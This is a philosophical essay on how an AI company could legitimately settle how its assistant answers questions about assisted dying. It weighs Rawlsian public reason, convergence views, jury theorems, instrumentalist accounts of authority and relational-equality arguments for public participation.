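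The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three assumptions behind the theorem: each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes for what they believe is right, and votes independently of the others. These assumptions presuppose a correct answer that the vote doesn't create, so the theorem can't show that there is a correct answer about assisted dying. If there is one, people also need a way to tell whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong about it. They can check a doctor's six-month prognosis after six months, but they have no comparable check on the judgement that helping someone die is wrong.

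Discussion also makes votes less independent. Suppose the 1,001 people divide evenly among five expert speakers and each person adopts their speaker's opinion. If each speaker is independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right only about 59% of the time. Good briefings can make up for this by raising *p*. Defenders of the theorem have also proved versions with weaker assumptions, but critics including Estlund doubt that real electorates meet the original ones.

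Hélène Landemore relies more on the variety of people who take part. She uses a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which holds that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers typically does better than a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, whereas someone in a mixed group can often find a way forward. Philosophers dispute both the theorem and her use of it. For value-laden technologies, the main difficulty is that Hong and Page assume everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better once they see them. A varied group might find a clearer way for the assistant to explain a prognosis to a patient, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the group to agree on whether the assistant should also give advice.

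Cristina Lafont argues in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* that self-rule requires decisions that are both good and made by the people themselves. A more accurate method therefore cannot replace discussion, as it could if discussion were valuable only for finding good answers. On this view, a company could not make its choice legitimate just by predicting what a fair discussion would conclude, even if the prediction were very accurate.

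### Aumann's theorem and its limits

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about agreement. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities, which are those they assign before seeing any evidence. Each then receives some private information and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

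Two doctors can reach a shared view without showing each other their evidence. Suppose both start at 50% that a patient will die within six months, and each runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time. The first doctor's test points to death, so she announces 80%. The second doctor's test points to survival, which alone would have put him at 20%. But he can infer her result from her announcement, and the two results cancel out, so he announces 50%. She can then infer his result, and she moves to 50% as well.

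Real people often start with different priors, update badly or doubt each other's honesty, so they can fail to agree even about facts. The theorem also concerns only how likely something is, not how much it matters. Both doctors may settle on 50% while one thinks that a patient with those odds should be able to get help to die and the other doesn't. If the second doctor learns that the first cares more about patients' control over their own deaths, that doesn't necessarily show that his own view was wrong.

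The doctors could treat "assisted dying is wrong" as the event and assign it a probability if there is a fact about whether it is wrong. To reach a shared view, they would also need the same prior probability for that claim and the same view of what counts as evidence for it, and a Catholic archbishop and a right-to-die campaigner share neither.

Some of the dispute over euthanasia is factual, such as whether legalisation leads relatives to put pressure on disabled people. MacAskill and Moorhouse use euthanasia as an example of a dispute that may, for some people, be entirely about consequences. Discussion could help those people agree, but it could do much less for people who would disagree even if they expected the same consequences.

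### Whether good reasoning converges

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. This gives them reason to expect agreement from good reasoning, because people who start with different views and correct their mistakes should all get closer to the truth. Agreement may take time, since moral evidence is hard to assess. Rawls thought this difficulty was one reason that careful people would weigh the evidence differently.

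Anti-realists deny that there are any such truths. They can accept that reflection removes factual errors and contradictions, but many different sets of values would survive it. They may still expect some convergence because people have similar needs, but they have no general reason to expect everyone to end up with the same values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most people with power seem unlikely to converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, even in good conditions and with advice from superintelligent AI. They don't give a probability. If moral realism is true, they think the correct view may seem alien to most people, who might then believe it without acting on it or avoid learning about it. If moral realism is false, they think people face too many open choices to settle them all in the same way, including how to weigh one good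 against another and how far to let reflection change their initial values.

They also warn against taking comfort from present agreement, which may exist partly because people haven't yet thought very hard. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. A longer consultation could therefore bring out disagreements that a short one would miss.

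But MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether people would agree almost exactly on the best possible future, which is much more agreement than a company needs to choose one product setting. They accept that people with very different outlooks already value health and autonomy, because these are useful for almost any purpose. That limited agreement might be enough to stop an assistant from encouraging a despairing teenager to die. It probably wouldn't settle how much weight to give a dying adult's wishes against the belief that life is sacred.

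Habermas rejected moral realism but still thought that moral claims could be right or wrong in a way that resembles being true or false. Agreement under good conditions is only a sign that a factual claim is true, but he thought it helps to make a norm valid. He could therefore expect people to converge on norms even though he didn't believe in independent moral facts. His critics complain that he never properly explained the resemblance to truth.

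Discussion can also be useful without ending in consensus. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, the philosopher Bernard Reber (2025) counts compromise and the acceptance of differences as forms of agreement too, and thinks clarifying a conflict can be an achievement. He distinguishes this pluralism from relativism, which treats moral disputes as impossible to resolve, and from the belief that only one moral position is possible. A mini-public might, for instance, agree that its members are divided over advice but not over information. From this meta-agreement, the company would learn which part of its decision most needs defending.

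MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in moral trade, where people with different values each give up something they care about less. If one person cares mainly about recycling and another about litter, the first can stop littering in return for the second starting to recycle. Trade is much harder when both sides care about the same thing but want incompatible versions of it, as worshippers of rival gods do. The law on assisted dying is close to that case, but an assistant's answers leave more room for trade. Opponents might put up with neutral information if every answer also described palliative care, and supporters would lose little by agreeing, so the two sides could reach a deal without either persuading the other.

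## The view that people need to agree on principles, not on the good

If two sides trade neutral information about assisted dying for a mention of palliative care, neither changes its mind, so either may abandon the deal as soon as it can get more. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) argued that people who will never agree about the good can do better than such a deal. They can agree on principles for using power over one another, and each can hold to those principles for their own moral reasons.

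### Why careful people still disagree

Rawls wanted to explain moral disagreement without assuming that somebody is ignorant, selfish or stupid. He listed six difficulties, the burdens of judgement, that affect anyone who reasons freely and well. All six arise in the dispute over assisted dying:

- The evidence is complex, for example on whether legalisation leads relatives to put pressure on disabled people.
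- People who agree on what matters can weigh it differently. Both sides care about suffering and about protecting the vulnerable.
- Concepts are vague in hard cases, such as who counts as terminally ill or what makes suffering unbearable.
- Experience shapes judgement. A woman who watched her father die in pain will probably see the question differently from a man who has outlived a fatal prognosis by ten years.
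- Different kinds of moral consideration, such as mercy and the duty not to kill, support opposite answers, and there is no common scale for comparing them.
- No society has room for every value. A country can't have both a medical profession that never ends a life and a right to a doctor's help in dying.

A Catholic archbishop who thinks assisted dying is wrong in principle can accept all this and still think he is right. He only has to recognise that someone can reject his view without reasoning badly. Rawls concluded that it would be unreasonable for him to use the state's power to impose his whole view of life on such a person.

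But as Waldron points out, people also disagree about justice, and for much the same reasons. Rawls came to accept that reasonable citizens would hold a family of different liberal conceptions of justice. He thought all of them would protect basic rights, give those rights priority, and ensure that people have the means to use them, but this is less agreement than "shared principles" suggests.

### Legitimacy and public reason

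Under Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, officials use political power properly only when they follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. The test applies to the constitution's essentials, not to each law, so a French citizen who thinks the new assisted-dying law is seriously wrong can still regard it as legitimate.

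Rawls added a standard for political argument, which he called public reason. When citizens and officials decide constitutional essentials or questions of basic justice, they should rely on political values that others can share, and on common sense and uncontroversial science. For example, an MP who opposes an assisted dying bill might argue that its safeguards won't protect frail patients from pressure, instead of arguing only that life is a gift from God. Rawls later allowed religious arguments into public debate, as long as the people making them also give adequate public reasons in due course.

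Public reasons, which people can understand without sharing a religion, can support both sides of a dispute. In 1997, Rawls and five other philosophers, among them Ronald Dworkin and Robert Nozick, urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a terminally ill patient's right to a doctor's help in dying. They argued that people should make such personal decisions according to their own convictions. The Court unanimously upheld state bans on this help, citing the protection of vulnerable people and the integrity of the medical profession.

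### A truce or a shared principle

Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for an agreement that each party keeps only because it is the best available at the moment. His example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration if it had become strong enough.

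In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the same principles for its own moral reasons. A Catholic might support toleration because she believes forced faith is worthless, and a sceptic because he believes nobody can be sure which faith is true. Neither has a reason to stop supporting toleration when their own side wins power, which is why Rawls thought that only an overlapping consensus is stable when power shifts.

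The palliative care deal could be a truce or an agreement on principle. Suppose a large chain of Catholic hospitals becomes the company's biggest customer. If the deal was a truce, opponents of assisted dying would push for an assistant that refuses to discuss it. But the archbishop might instead have accepted neutral information because he thinks he owes the sick a truthful answer, and the campaigner because patients can't choose an option they have never heard of. The new customer would not affect either reason.

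Rawls's argument is about people's motives, and it doesn't show that truces are always short. A truce can last for generations if the balance of power holds, and a consensus can break down if people's beliefs change. Rawls also thought a truce could grow into a consensus, as people who had reluctantly accepted toleration came to value it and adjusted their beliefs to fit. Political realists are wary of basing politics on moral agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the realist Bernard Williams thought the first political question was how to secure order and the conditions for cooperation, though he also thought a state must justify how it does so.

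In the assistant example, the company has more power than either side and could change the setting overnight. An overlapping consensus among its users would therefore be stable only if the company also had a moral reason to keep to it.

### Different reasons for the same rule

Rawls expected citizens to have their own deeper reasons for a principle, but he also wanted a public case for it based on shared political values. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus (1952–2020) thought such a case was unnecessary. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he argued that a moral rule has authority over people if each of them has enough reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no common rule. Philosophers call this a convergence view.

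Suppose three people judge possible rules for AI assistants, and that without a common rule each company would do as it liked:

| Person | Prefers to no common rule | Likes less than no common rule | Reason to accept neutral information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archbishop | Refusal, neutral information | Advice | A truthful answer may lead someone to a hospice |
| Right-to-die campaigner | Advice, neutral information | Refusal | Patients need to know their options |
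| Disabled man who fears pressure | Neutral information, refusal | Advice | Facts put less pressure on people than advice does |

Providing neutral information is the only rule that all three prefer to having no rule, so it is the only one with authority over them. They support it for different reasons, and the archbishop and the campaigner would each have preferred another rule.

Suppose the group also includes a woman who thinks a machine should never discuss death with anybody, and who would rather have no common rule than one that requires it to. With her included, no rule passes. Gaus accepted that many proposed rules would fail in this way, and held that people then keep their freedom. But with an assistant, it isn't clear whose freedom that is. If it is the company's, her objection has only let the company decide alone. If it is the users', the company could let each of them choose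 a setting, but the disabled man would still worry about what other people's assistants tell them.

Jonathan Quong, who defends a view closer to Rawls's, objects that convergence can be insincere. A campaigner who thinks the Church's teaching is false would rely on that teaching to win the archbishop's support. Defenders of convergence reply that nobody is deceived if everyone knows why the others accept the rule. That seems right, as long as the company doesn't tell different groups different things about what the assistant will do.

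### Agreeing on cases instead

When people disagree, Rawls moves to more abstract principles in search of common ground. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein often recommends moving to particular cases instead. He calls the results incompletely theorised agreements, because people agree on what to do without agreeing on the theory behind it. These agreements make losing easier to bear, since a ruling on one case doesn't reject anyone's whole outlook.

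The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s. He saw that its members, who came from different religions and professions, largely agreed on which experiments were acceptable but disagreed about why.

The company could try this by giving a mini-public three conversations to judge. In one, a despairing 17-year-old asks how to die. In another, a terminally ill woman in Madrid asks how to apply for euthanasia under Spanish law. In the third, a son asks how to suggest assisted dying to his mother, who has never mentioned it. The members might agree that the assistant should get the teenager help, explain the law to the woman, and warn the son about putting pressure on his mother. They could agree on this without settling whether assisted dying is wrong.

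*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes both methods as ways for legal systems to handle disagreement, through broad constitutional principles or narrow applications of precedent. But the assistant will face millions of conversations that no panel has discussed, and someone has to decide which precedents they resemble. A model trained on examples may extend those examples in ways nobody chose, whereas a judge gives reasons for treating two cases alike.

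Sunstein's caution also led him to disagree with Rawls about assisted dying. In *The Right to Die* (1997), he argued that the Supreme Court should not strike down bans on it. A company that shared his caution would decide as little as it could for now and expect to revisit those decisions.

### Gabriel's three proposals for AI

Rawls developed his theory for states. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied it to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate goals or values. He argued that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. He thought it very unlikely that any existing theory is the whole truth. He also thought that people who found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence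 and argument, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on those who disagreed.

Gabriel considered three fair ways to choose principles. One is to look for a global overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people around the world support for different reasons. He argued that national principles are not enough because some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet. His main candidate for shared principles is human rights. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they think rights promote welfare.

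He also saw that rights against violence and interference have wide support but give designers little guidance, while rights to things such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Another difficulty is that both sides of a dispute can appeal to rights. On assisted dying, opponents can appeal to the right to life and supporters to the right to control one's own body.

Gabriel then turned to published codes of AI ethics. Anna Jobin and colleagues had reviewed 84 documents in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

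His second proposal uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe. He suggested, more tentatively, that they would want it to remain under human control. They might also insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

Gabriel and other researchers later tested part of this idea in five experiments with 2,508 people, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their position in the group were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position. The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that political orientation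 made little difference.

The experiments hid people's positions but not their moral beliefs. Hiding positions may be enough when people are dividing up resources, where bias comes mainly from self-interest, but the archbishop would oppose assisted dying whatever position he held. A full veil would hide his religion from him too. People behind it would have to decide whether feeling pressure to die is worse than suffering without help, and they would no longer have the convictions they normally use to decide.

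The third proposal is social choice, which means combining people's separate views by a fair method. Gabriel warned that this faces deep mathematical problems, the best known of which goes back to Condorcet. Suppose 99 people form three equal groups:

- The first group prefers refusal to information, and information to advice.
- The second prefers information to advice, and advice to refusal.
- The third prefers advice to refusal, and refusal to information, because it thinks bare facts without a caring conversation are the worst response.

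Refusal beats information by 66 votes to 33, information beats advice by 66 to 33, and advice beats refusal by 66 to 33. Whichever setting the company picks, two-thirds of the group prefer another. If the company holds two votes in a row, it can get any result it wants by choosing which pair comes first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions, including one that rules out cycles like this one.

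Gabriel saw more promise in people discussing and voting on an AI system's basic principles than in continuously adding up their preferences. He also thought the three proposals could be combined.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

By 2022, Gabriel was arguing that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they become part of the institutions that shape people's rights and opportunities. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling developed this into a general account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

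Gabriel and Keeling argue that two common accounts of alignment are incomplete, because AI systems work in many settings and affect many parties. One account is that an AI system should follow human intentions, and the other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the assistant example, following the user's intentions would do nothing for the disabled man, who isn't the user. Requiring the assistant to be harmless doesn't settle much either, since the archbishop thinks it harmful to help someone die and the campaigner thinks it harmful to refuse.

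Gabriel and Keeling also argue that these accounts have the wrong kind of justification. They think a company has to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value, and that showing the accounts make a useful product does not do this. They propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes, which they expect to produce different principles for different contexts.

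This view is close to Hampshire's, but it also requires that the principles be justifiable to those affected. People need not agree on what is good, but they must agree on what makes a process fair, which Hampshire's critics thought was just as contested.

### Whether actual consultation becomes redundant

Rawls's principle of legitimacy concerns what citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse, which a philosopher might work out without asking anybody. If the company's setting is acceptable to all reasonable people, a consultation seems to add nothing, and if it isn't, a favourable result can't make it acceptable. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov reach a partly similar conclusion in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), that researchers should focus less on involving people in training AI and more on holding it accountable to those its decisions affect.

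One reply is that people often guess wrongly about what others could accept. If the company's staff have never met a disabled person who fears assisted dying, they have little basis for saying what such a person could accept. Habermas insisted on actual discussion for this reason. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a softer version of this requirement, in which an AI system predicts the counterarguments of those affected, but adds that current simulations fall short on contested ethical questions.

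Gabriel suggests a different reply. A democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed certain principles, and he thinks this endorsement makes the principles binding in a way that a good justification alone would not. Similarly, even a fair contract doesn't bind someone who never signed it.

The reply about mistaken guesses supports consultation as a source of evidence, but not as a source of legitimacy. Gabriel's reply could support consultation as a source of legitimacy, but he was writing about voting and other democratic processes, and people who answer a consultation haven't endorsed whatever the company later decides.

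### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls requires a principle to be acceptable only to reasonable people. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer fair terms and keep to them if others do. They also accept the burdens of judgement, so they won't use the state to suppress other reasonable views. Someone who wants to outlaw a rival religion is unreasonable by definition, so his objection doesn't count against the principles. Marilyn Friedman and other critics say that Rawls gets his agreement by leaving out the people who would refuse it.

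A company could easily misuse the idea. Suppose 12 people in a group of 100 reject any assistant that discusses assisted dying. If the company calls them unreasonable, it can claim that its setting is acceptable to every reasonable person.

Quong replies to critics of Rawls that political liberals are working out what people who already accept freedom and equality can justify to each other, not trying to win over those who reject these values. This position is consistent, but it gives people outside the group no reason of their own to accept the result, which is a serious limit for a product used in societies that don't share liberal assumptions. *Societal and technological progress*, an essay on living with deep differences, goes further and treats even the standards for judging facts as varying between cultures. If that is right, public reason will also exclude some people because it relies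 on common sense and accepted science.

Rawls's definition of "reasonable" also excludes fewer people than it may seem to, because it concerns what people would force on others, not how strongly they hold their beliefs. An archbishop who argues against a bill, loses the vote and accepts the result can be reasonable. Wanting the assistant to refuse doesn't make the 12 objectors unreasonable, so to exclude their objections, the company would have to show that they reject fair terms. Gaus counts almost everyone's objections, so far fewer rules pass under his view.

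### Whether shared principles settle a design choice

People can often agree on a principle because it leaves the difficult part open. Sunstein noticed that people writing a constitution may agree on freedom of speech without agreeing on what it covers. Similarly, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that a user and an AI model may both use the word "fairness" but mean different things by it.

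*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* derives guidelines from Rawls's theory of justice, including one that AI systems must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. The archbishop and the campaigner could both accept that principle, and the company still wouldn't know whether its assistant should refuse, inform or advise. A longer list might not help, because according to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a narrow set of values leaves a lot of room for interpretation, while a broad set may contain conflicts.

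Once people agree on principles, somebody has to interpret them. This is often done by annotators, who compare a model's possible answers so that developers can train it on their judgements. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges who apply abstract principles to conflicting cases, and argues that current methods give annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny. If one annotator prioritises a patient's peace of mind and another prioritises full information, both can say they followed the agreed principles.

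Gabriel and Keeling answer that fair processes can produce principles for particular contexts, though their claims have become more modest. The promised set of principles was "complete" in an early summary of their argument, but only "fuller" in the version for Gabriel's Oxford talk in January 2025. Sunstein's cases could fill some of the remaining gaps.

Even thin principles can rule out some forms of advice. Almost everyone could agree that an assistant must not lie about the law, hide the existence of palliative care, or urge a frightened person to die. But those principles probably wouldn't settle whether the assistant should refuse or give neutral information. The company would need another way to decide, such as a vote, a law or its own judgement.

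### What is left to ask the public

A company that accepted Rawls's view would ask people what they could accept rather than what they most want. Suppose that in a group of 100, 45 people most want advice, 35 refusal and 20 neutral information. A survey of first choices would favour advice. But if 90 of them could accept neutral information and only 50 could accept advice, those figures would be more useful to a company looking for shared principles.

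The company would also need to know why people accept a rule. Some AI developers have asked the public for principles for their models, but a list of popular principles doesn't show whether people hold them as moral commitments or as the best deal they can get. The company could ask participants whether they would keep the rule if their own side controlled the assistant. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but the archbishop's answer would help to show whether the palliative care deal is a truce or part of an overlapping consensus.

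Consultation can also test the company's claims about what people could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. A company can't justify its power that way without knowing what those beliefs are. Suppose it assumes that any reasonable opponent could accept neutral information, but opponents in a mini-public reject its draft answers because a list of clinics reads like an invitation. The company could remove the list and ask again, though supporters might then say that patients can't use a legal right without knowing where to go. People may also reject a setting because they misunderstand how the assistant works, or accept one because they are tired of arguing, so the company has to examine their reasons as well as count their answers.

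## The view that the decision must be right, whoever was asked

A setting that everyone could accept might still do harm. If neutral information about assisted dying led some frightened people to end their lives when they would otherwise have recovered, the company could hardly defend itself by saying that 90 out of 100 people had been willing to accept the setting. Instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions only by the decisions it produces. On their view, the company owes people a good assistant and should consult them only if that would make the assistant better.

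### Raz on following someone else's judgement

Joseph Raz's theory of authority ties legitimacy to competence through three claims, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the dependence thesis, an authority's right to direct people depends on reasons those people already have. A doctor who tells a patient to take a drug must base that instruction on the patient's reasons, such as wanting to breathe more easily, and not on the hospital's budget. Under the normal justification thesis, the doctor has authority if the patient is likely to act better on those reasons by treating the instructions as binding than by deciding for herself. Under the pre-emption thesis, the instruction then replaces some of the patient's own reasons, so she shouldn't just weigh it alongside them.

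Suppose the patient would choose the right treatment 60% of the time and the doctor 90%. If she follows the doctor only when she agrees, she always acts on her own judgement and is right 60% of the time. She benefits from the doctor's competence only if she sometimes follows instructions she disagrees with.

Suppose the company's staff would choose the right response in 60 out of 100 conversations about assisted dying, a public panel in 70, and specialists in medicine, law and suicide prevention in 90. Under Raz's test, the staff should follow the specialists, even when the panel disagrees.

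The test's implications for users are less clear. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that AI systems usually restrict people without commanding them. A self-driving car that won't break a speed limit doesn't order anyone to slow down, and an assistant that refuses to discuss assisted dying gives the user no directive to follow. Raz's test also compares an authority's judgement with that of a particular person. A panicking 17-year-old would probably do better under the specialists' rule than alone, but a retired palliative care doctor asking about her own illness might not.

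Critics including Estlund and Lafont object that Raz confuses knowing what people should do with having the right to make them do it. Raz replies that this shows only that knowledge isn't enough for authority, not that it's unnecessary. If knowledge is necessary, a fair consultation can't make a badly informed rule legitimate.

### Arneson on power over others

The American philosopher Richard Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of political power. He thinks power should go to whoever will use it best. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) begins with a similar idea from a play by Bertolt Brecht, that "things belong to people who are good for them".

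Arneson's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from the fact that political power is power over other people. Someone who votes helps to govern everyone else's life, whereas someone who chooses her own religion mainly governs her own. He holds that only the interests or rights of the people under a power can justify it. So a voter's wish to have a say can't justify giving him a vote, but good results for the people he helps to govern can.

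By the same argument, a healthy panel member who helps choose the assistant's setting has a little power over a dying woman he will never meet. She could ask why his opinion should affect what she hears, and his wish to be consulted would be a poor answer. But the company has no basic right to decide either. Owning the assistant gives it a claim to decide only if its control leads to better results.

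Arneson and Steven Wall judge results by how close they come to an ideal of equality, and would accept unequal political power if it brought society closer to that ideal. Their critics reply that political equality is one of the most important kinds of equality. Rawls and Waldron objected that utilitarian versions of instrumentalism give people who lose out no reason to accept the result. A disabled man who hears that the company's setting does the most good overall may fairly ask why he should bear the risk.

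### Wrongs that no majority can license

Suppose 85 of 100 panel members approve an assistant that brings up assisted dying whenever a severely disabled user asks about the cost of care. Many people who think majorities should usually decide would still call its deployment illegitimate.

One explanation is that disabled people's rights can outweigh the majority's claim to decide. Another, which Dworkin and Christiano defend in different forms, is that majorities have authority only because voting treats people as equals. On this view, a decision that treats some people as inferiors has no authority to weigh against their rights. A larger majority might therefore make some difference on the first explanation but none on the second. Both explanations were developed for legislatures, whose decisions are binding. A consultation has less authority, so it can hardly legitimize a decision that a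 legislature's vote can't.

A majority can also wrong people while trying to treat them well. If 15 disabled people sit on every panel of 100 and consistently disagree with the other 85 about what counts as good treatment, they will lose every time. Christiano thinks such a persistent minority is publicly treated as inferior, which weakens the majority's authority over it. The company could reduce the problem by consulting disabled people separately and requiring specific reasons for overruling them.

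### What a panel adds to the specialists

If the specialists would do better than the panel, an instrumentalist needs a reason to hold a panel. One possible reason is that specialists don't know everything people need. John Dewey thought that even capable experts need public discussion to show them where the problems are and to correct their biases. For instance, a suicide prevention specialist may not realise that some patients ask the assistant about dying because they fear upsetting their families.

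Steingrüber and Baum accept that people may know better than experts what is good for them. But they think anyone who relies on this has to show that participation improves results, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. In practice, a random panel may also not include anyone who is dying, so the company would probably learn more by interviewing patients and carers.

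A panel might also catch the specialists' mistakes, because people who qualify as experts often have similar backgrounds and may share biases that none of them notices. But the company would still have to correct those mistakes, and panel members can't vote its managers out if it doesn't. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and the usual explanation is that politicians there have to respond to poor people's needs to win elections. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't favour the panel either, because the company could apply it to a vote among specialists instead.

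Consultation may also make people trust a good rule. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Letting the groups discuss and try out other divisions made the algorithm seem fairer, although 80% of the groups kept its division. Explaining the algorithm didn't make it seem fairer.

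Greater trust would be valuable if it made people in a crisis more willing to call a helpline, but a company could use the same method to build trust in a bad rule. Wielinga and Buijsman note that the participants may have seen that no other division was better, in which case their trust had a good basis.

### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He makes five arguments:

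- Wider participation rests on weak grounds, because AI creates no new demand for legitimation that participation would meet.
- It duplicates existing governance. In the assistant example, legislatures and courts already decide what the law on assisted dying is.
- It takes resources that the worst-off lack, including time, money, social connections and the freedom to organise. The process therefore favours people who are already better off.
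- It is morally short-sighted, so it leads to popular oversights and creates moral problems of its own. For example, panel members who had just heard a dying man describe his pain might forget about people who would feel pressure to die.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it, such as biased hiring software, because involving more people won't necessarily fix them.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A health regulator that answered to elected politicians might then set rules for assistants. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also argues for indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be slow and costly and would burden participants.

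The cost argument applies less to a small mini-public that pays its members than to an open invitation to comment. The duplication argument is weak where the law lets the company decide how the assistant behaves. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that eight common objections to democratising AI are misconceptions.

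### The reply from relational equality

Relational equality is the ideal of a society in which nobody has a higher rank than anyone else. People who hold it think the distribution of power matters in itself, not just for its results. Niko Kolodny argues, for example, that people with more power over the use of force have a higher status, because that power usually determines who gets other kinds of power. A company that runs an assistant doesn't use force, so his argument doesn't apply directly.

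Wielinga and Buijsman instead use the American philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination. Young held that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation", meaning that they have no such control in return. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people do and are hard to avoid, so these people are dominated if they have no control over the developers. They conclude that developers should share control with them, even if this wouldn't improve the results. In their view, groups that already suffer oppression especially need representation, and decision-makers must give these groups' views due weight.

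Wielinga and Buijsman also answer Himmelreich directly. They think the algorithms behind social networks and search engines do create a new need for legitimation, because the services couldn't have such wide effects without these algorithms. Existing laws don't make participation redundant, because they leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated material wouldn't mean that citizens had agreed to let AI replace translators. They think effective representation of oppressed groups would probably reduce injustice. They concede there may be better remedies, but results aren't their only reason for wanting participation.

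Wielinga and Buijsman take the burden of participation more seriously. Following the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, they warn of epistemic exploitation, in which an institution uses marginalised people's knowledge mainly for its own benefit. Pohlhaus compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. The company could do something similar if it repeatedly asked disabled panellists to explain why they fear pressure to die, then used their answers to make the assistant easier to sell. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, recording their views so that people can check what effect those views had, and involving participants in governance more than in detailed design.

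Their argument from domination requires more than consultation, though. They also cite studies showing that people want a voice and want decision-makers to take their needs seriously, and they think these findings lead to the same requirements as Young's theory. But the company could take everyone's needs seriously and still decide alone, and under Young's definition it would then dominate people, because they would have no control over it in return. Relational equality therefore supports sharing power much more clearly than it supports consultation.

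An instrumentalist could also reduce domination without consulting anyone. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily shop elsewhere, any more than a vegan supermarket does. Regulators could ensure that people can choose between assistants with different settings, but that wouldn't protect non-users such as the disabled man.

### Who certifies the answer?

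The claim that specialists would be right in 90 conversations out of 100 assumes that someone can count the right answers. Specialists can count them on factual matters, but not on whether it is good for a dying person to choose when to die. The company could get almost any answer on that by choosing different ethicists.

Raz could reply that legitimacy depends on the reasons people really have, whatever anyone believes about them. That may be true, but the company still has to decide what those reasons are. The archbishop thinks everyone has a decisive reason not to help someone die, so he would expect people to act better by following the Church. The campaigner thinks the patient's own wishes matter most. Both could accept Raz's test and still choose different authorities. Steingrüber and Baum call this kind of problem a justificatory gap, because a company can't justify imposing a rule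 on the grounds that it is correct if it can't show that it is.

Experts may not need to be certain, however. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. Experts assign each moral view a probability and score each option according to each view. They then multiply the scores by the probabilities, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose they give the assistant's settings these scores:

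| Setting | If helping someone die is always wrong | If patients should control their own deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 10 | −10 |
| Neutral information | −5 | 6 |
| Advice | −40 | 10 |

If the experts give the first view a probability of 40% and the second 60%, refusal scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. Information scores 1.6 and advice −10, so information has the highest score. But refusal scores highest if the first view's probability is above about 52%, and advice does if it is below about 10%. The archbishop and the campaigner would choose very different probabilities and would probably reject each other's scores too, so the calculation makes their disagreement more precise but doesn't show who is right.

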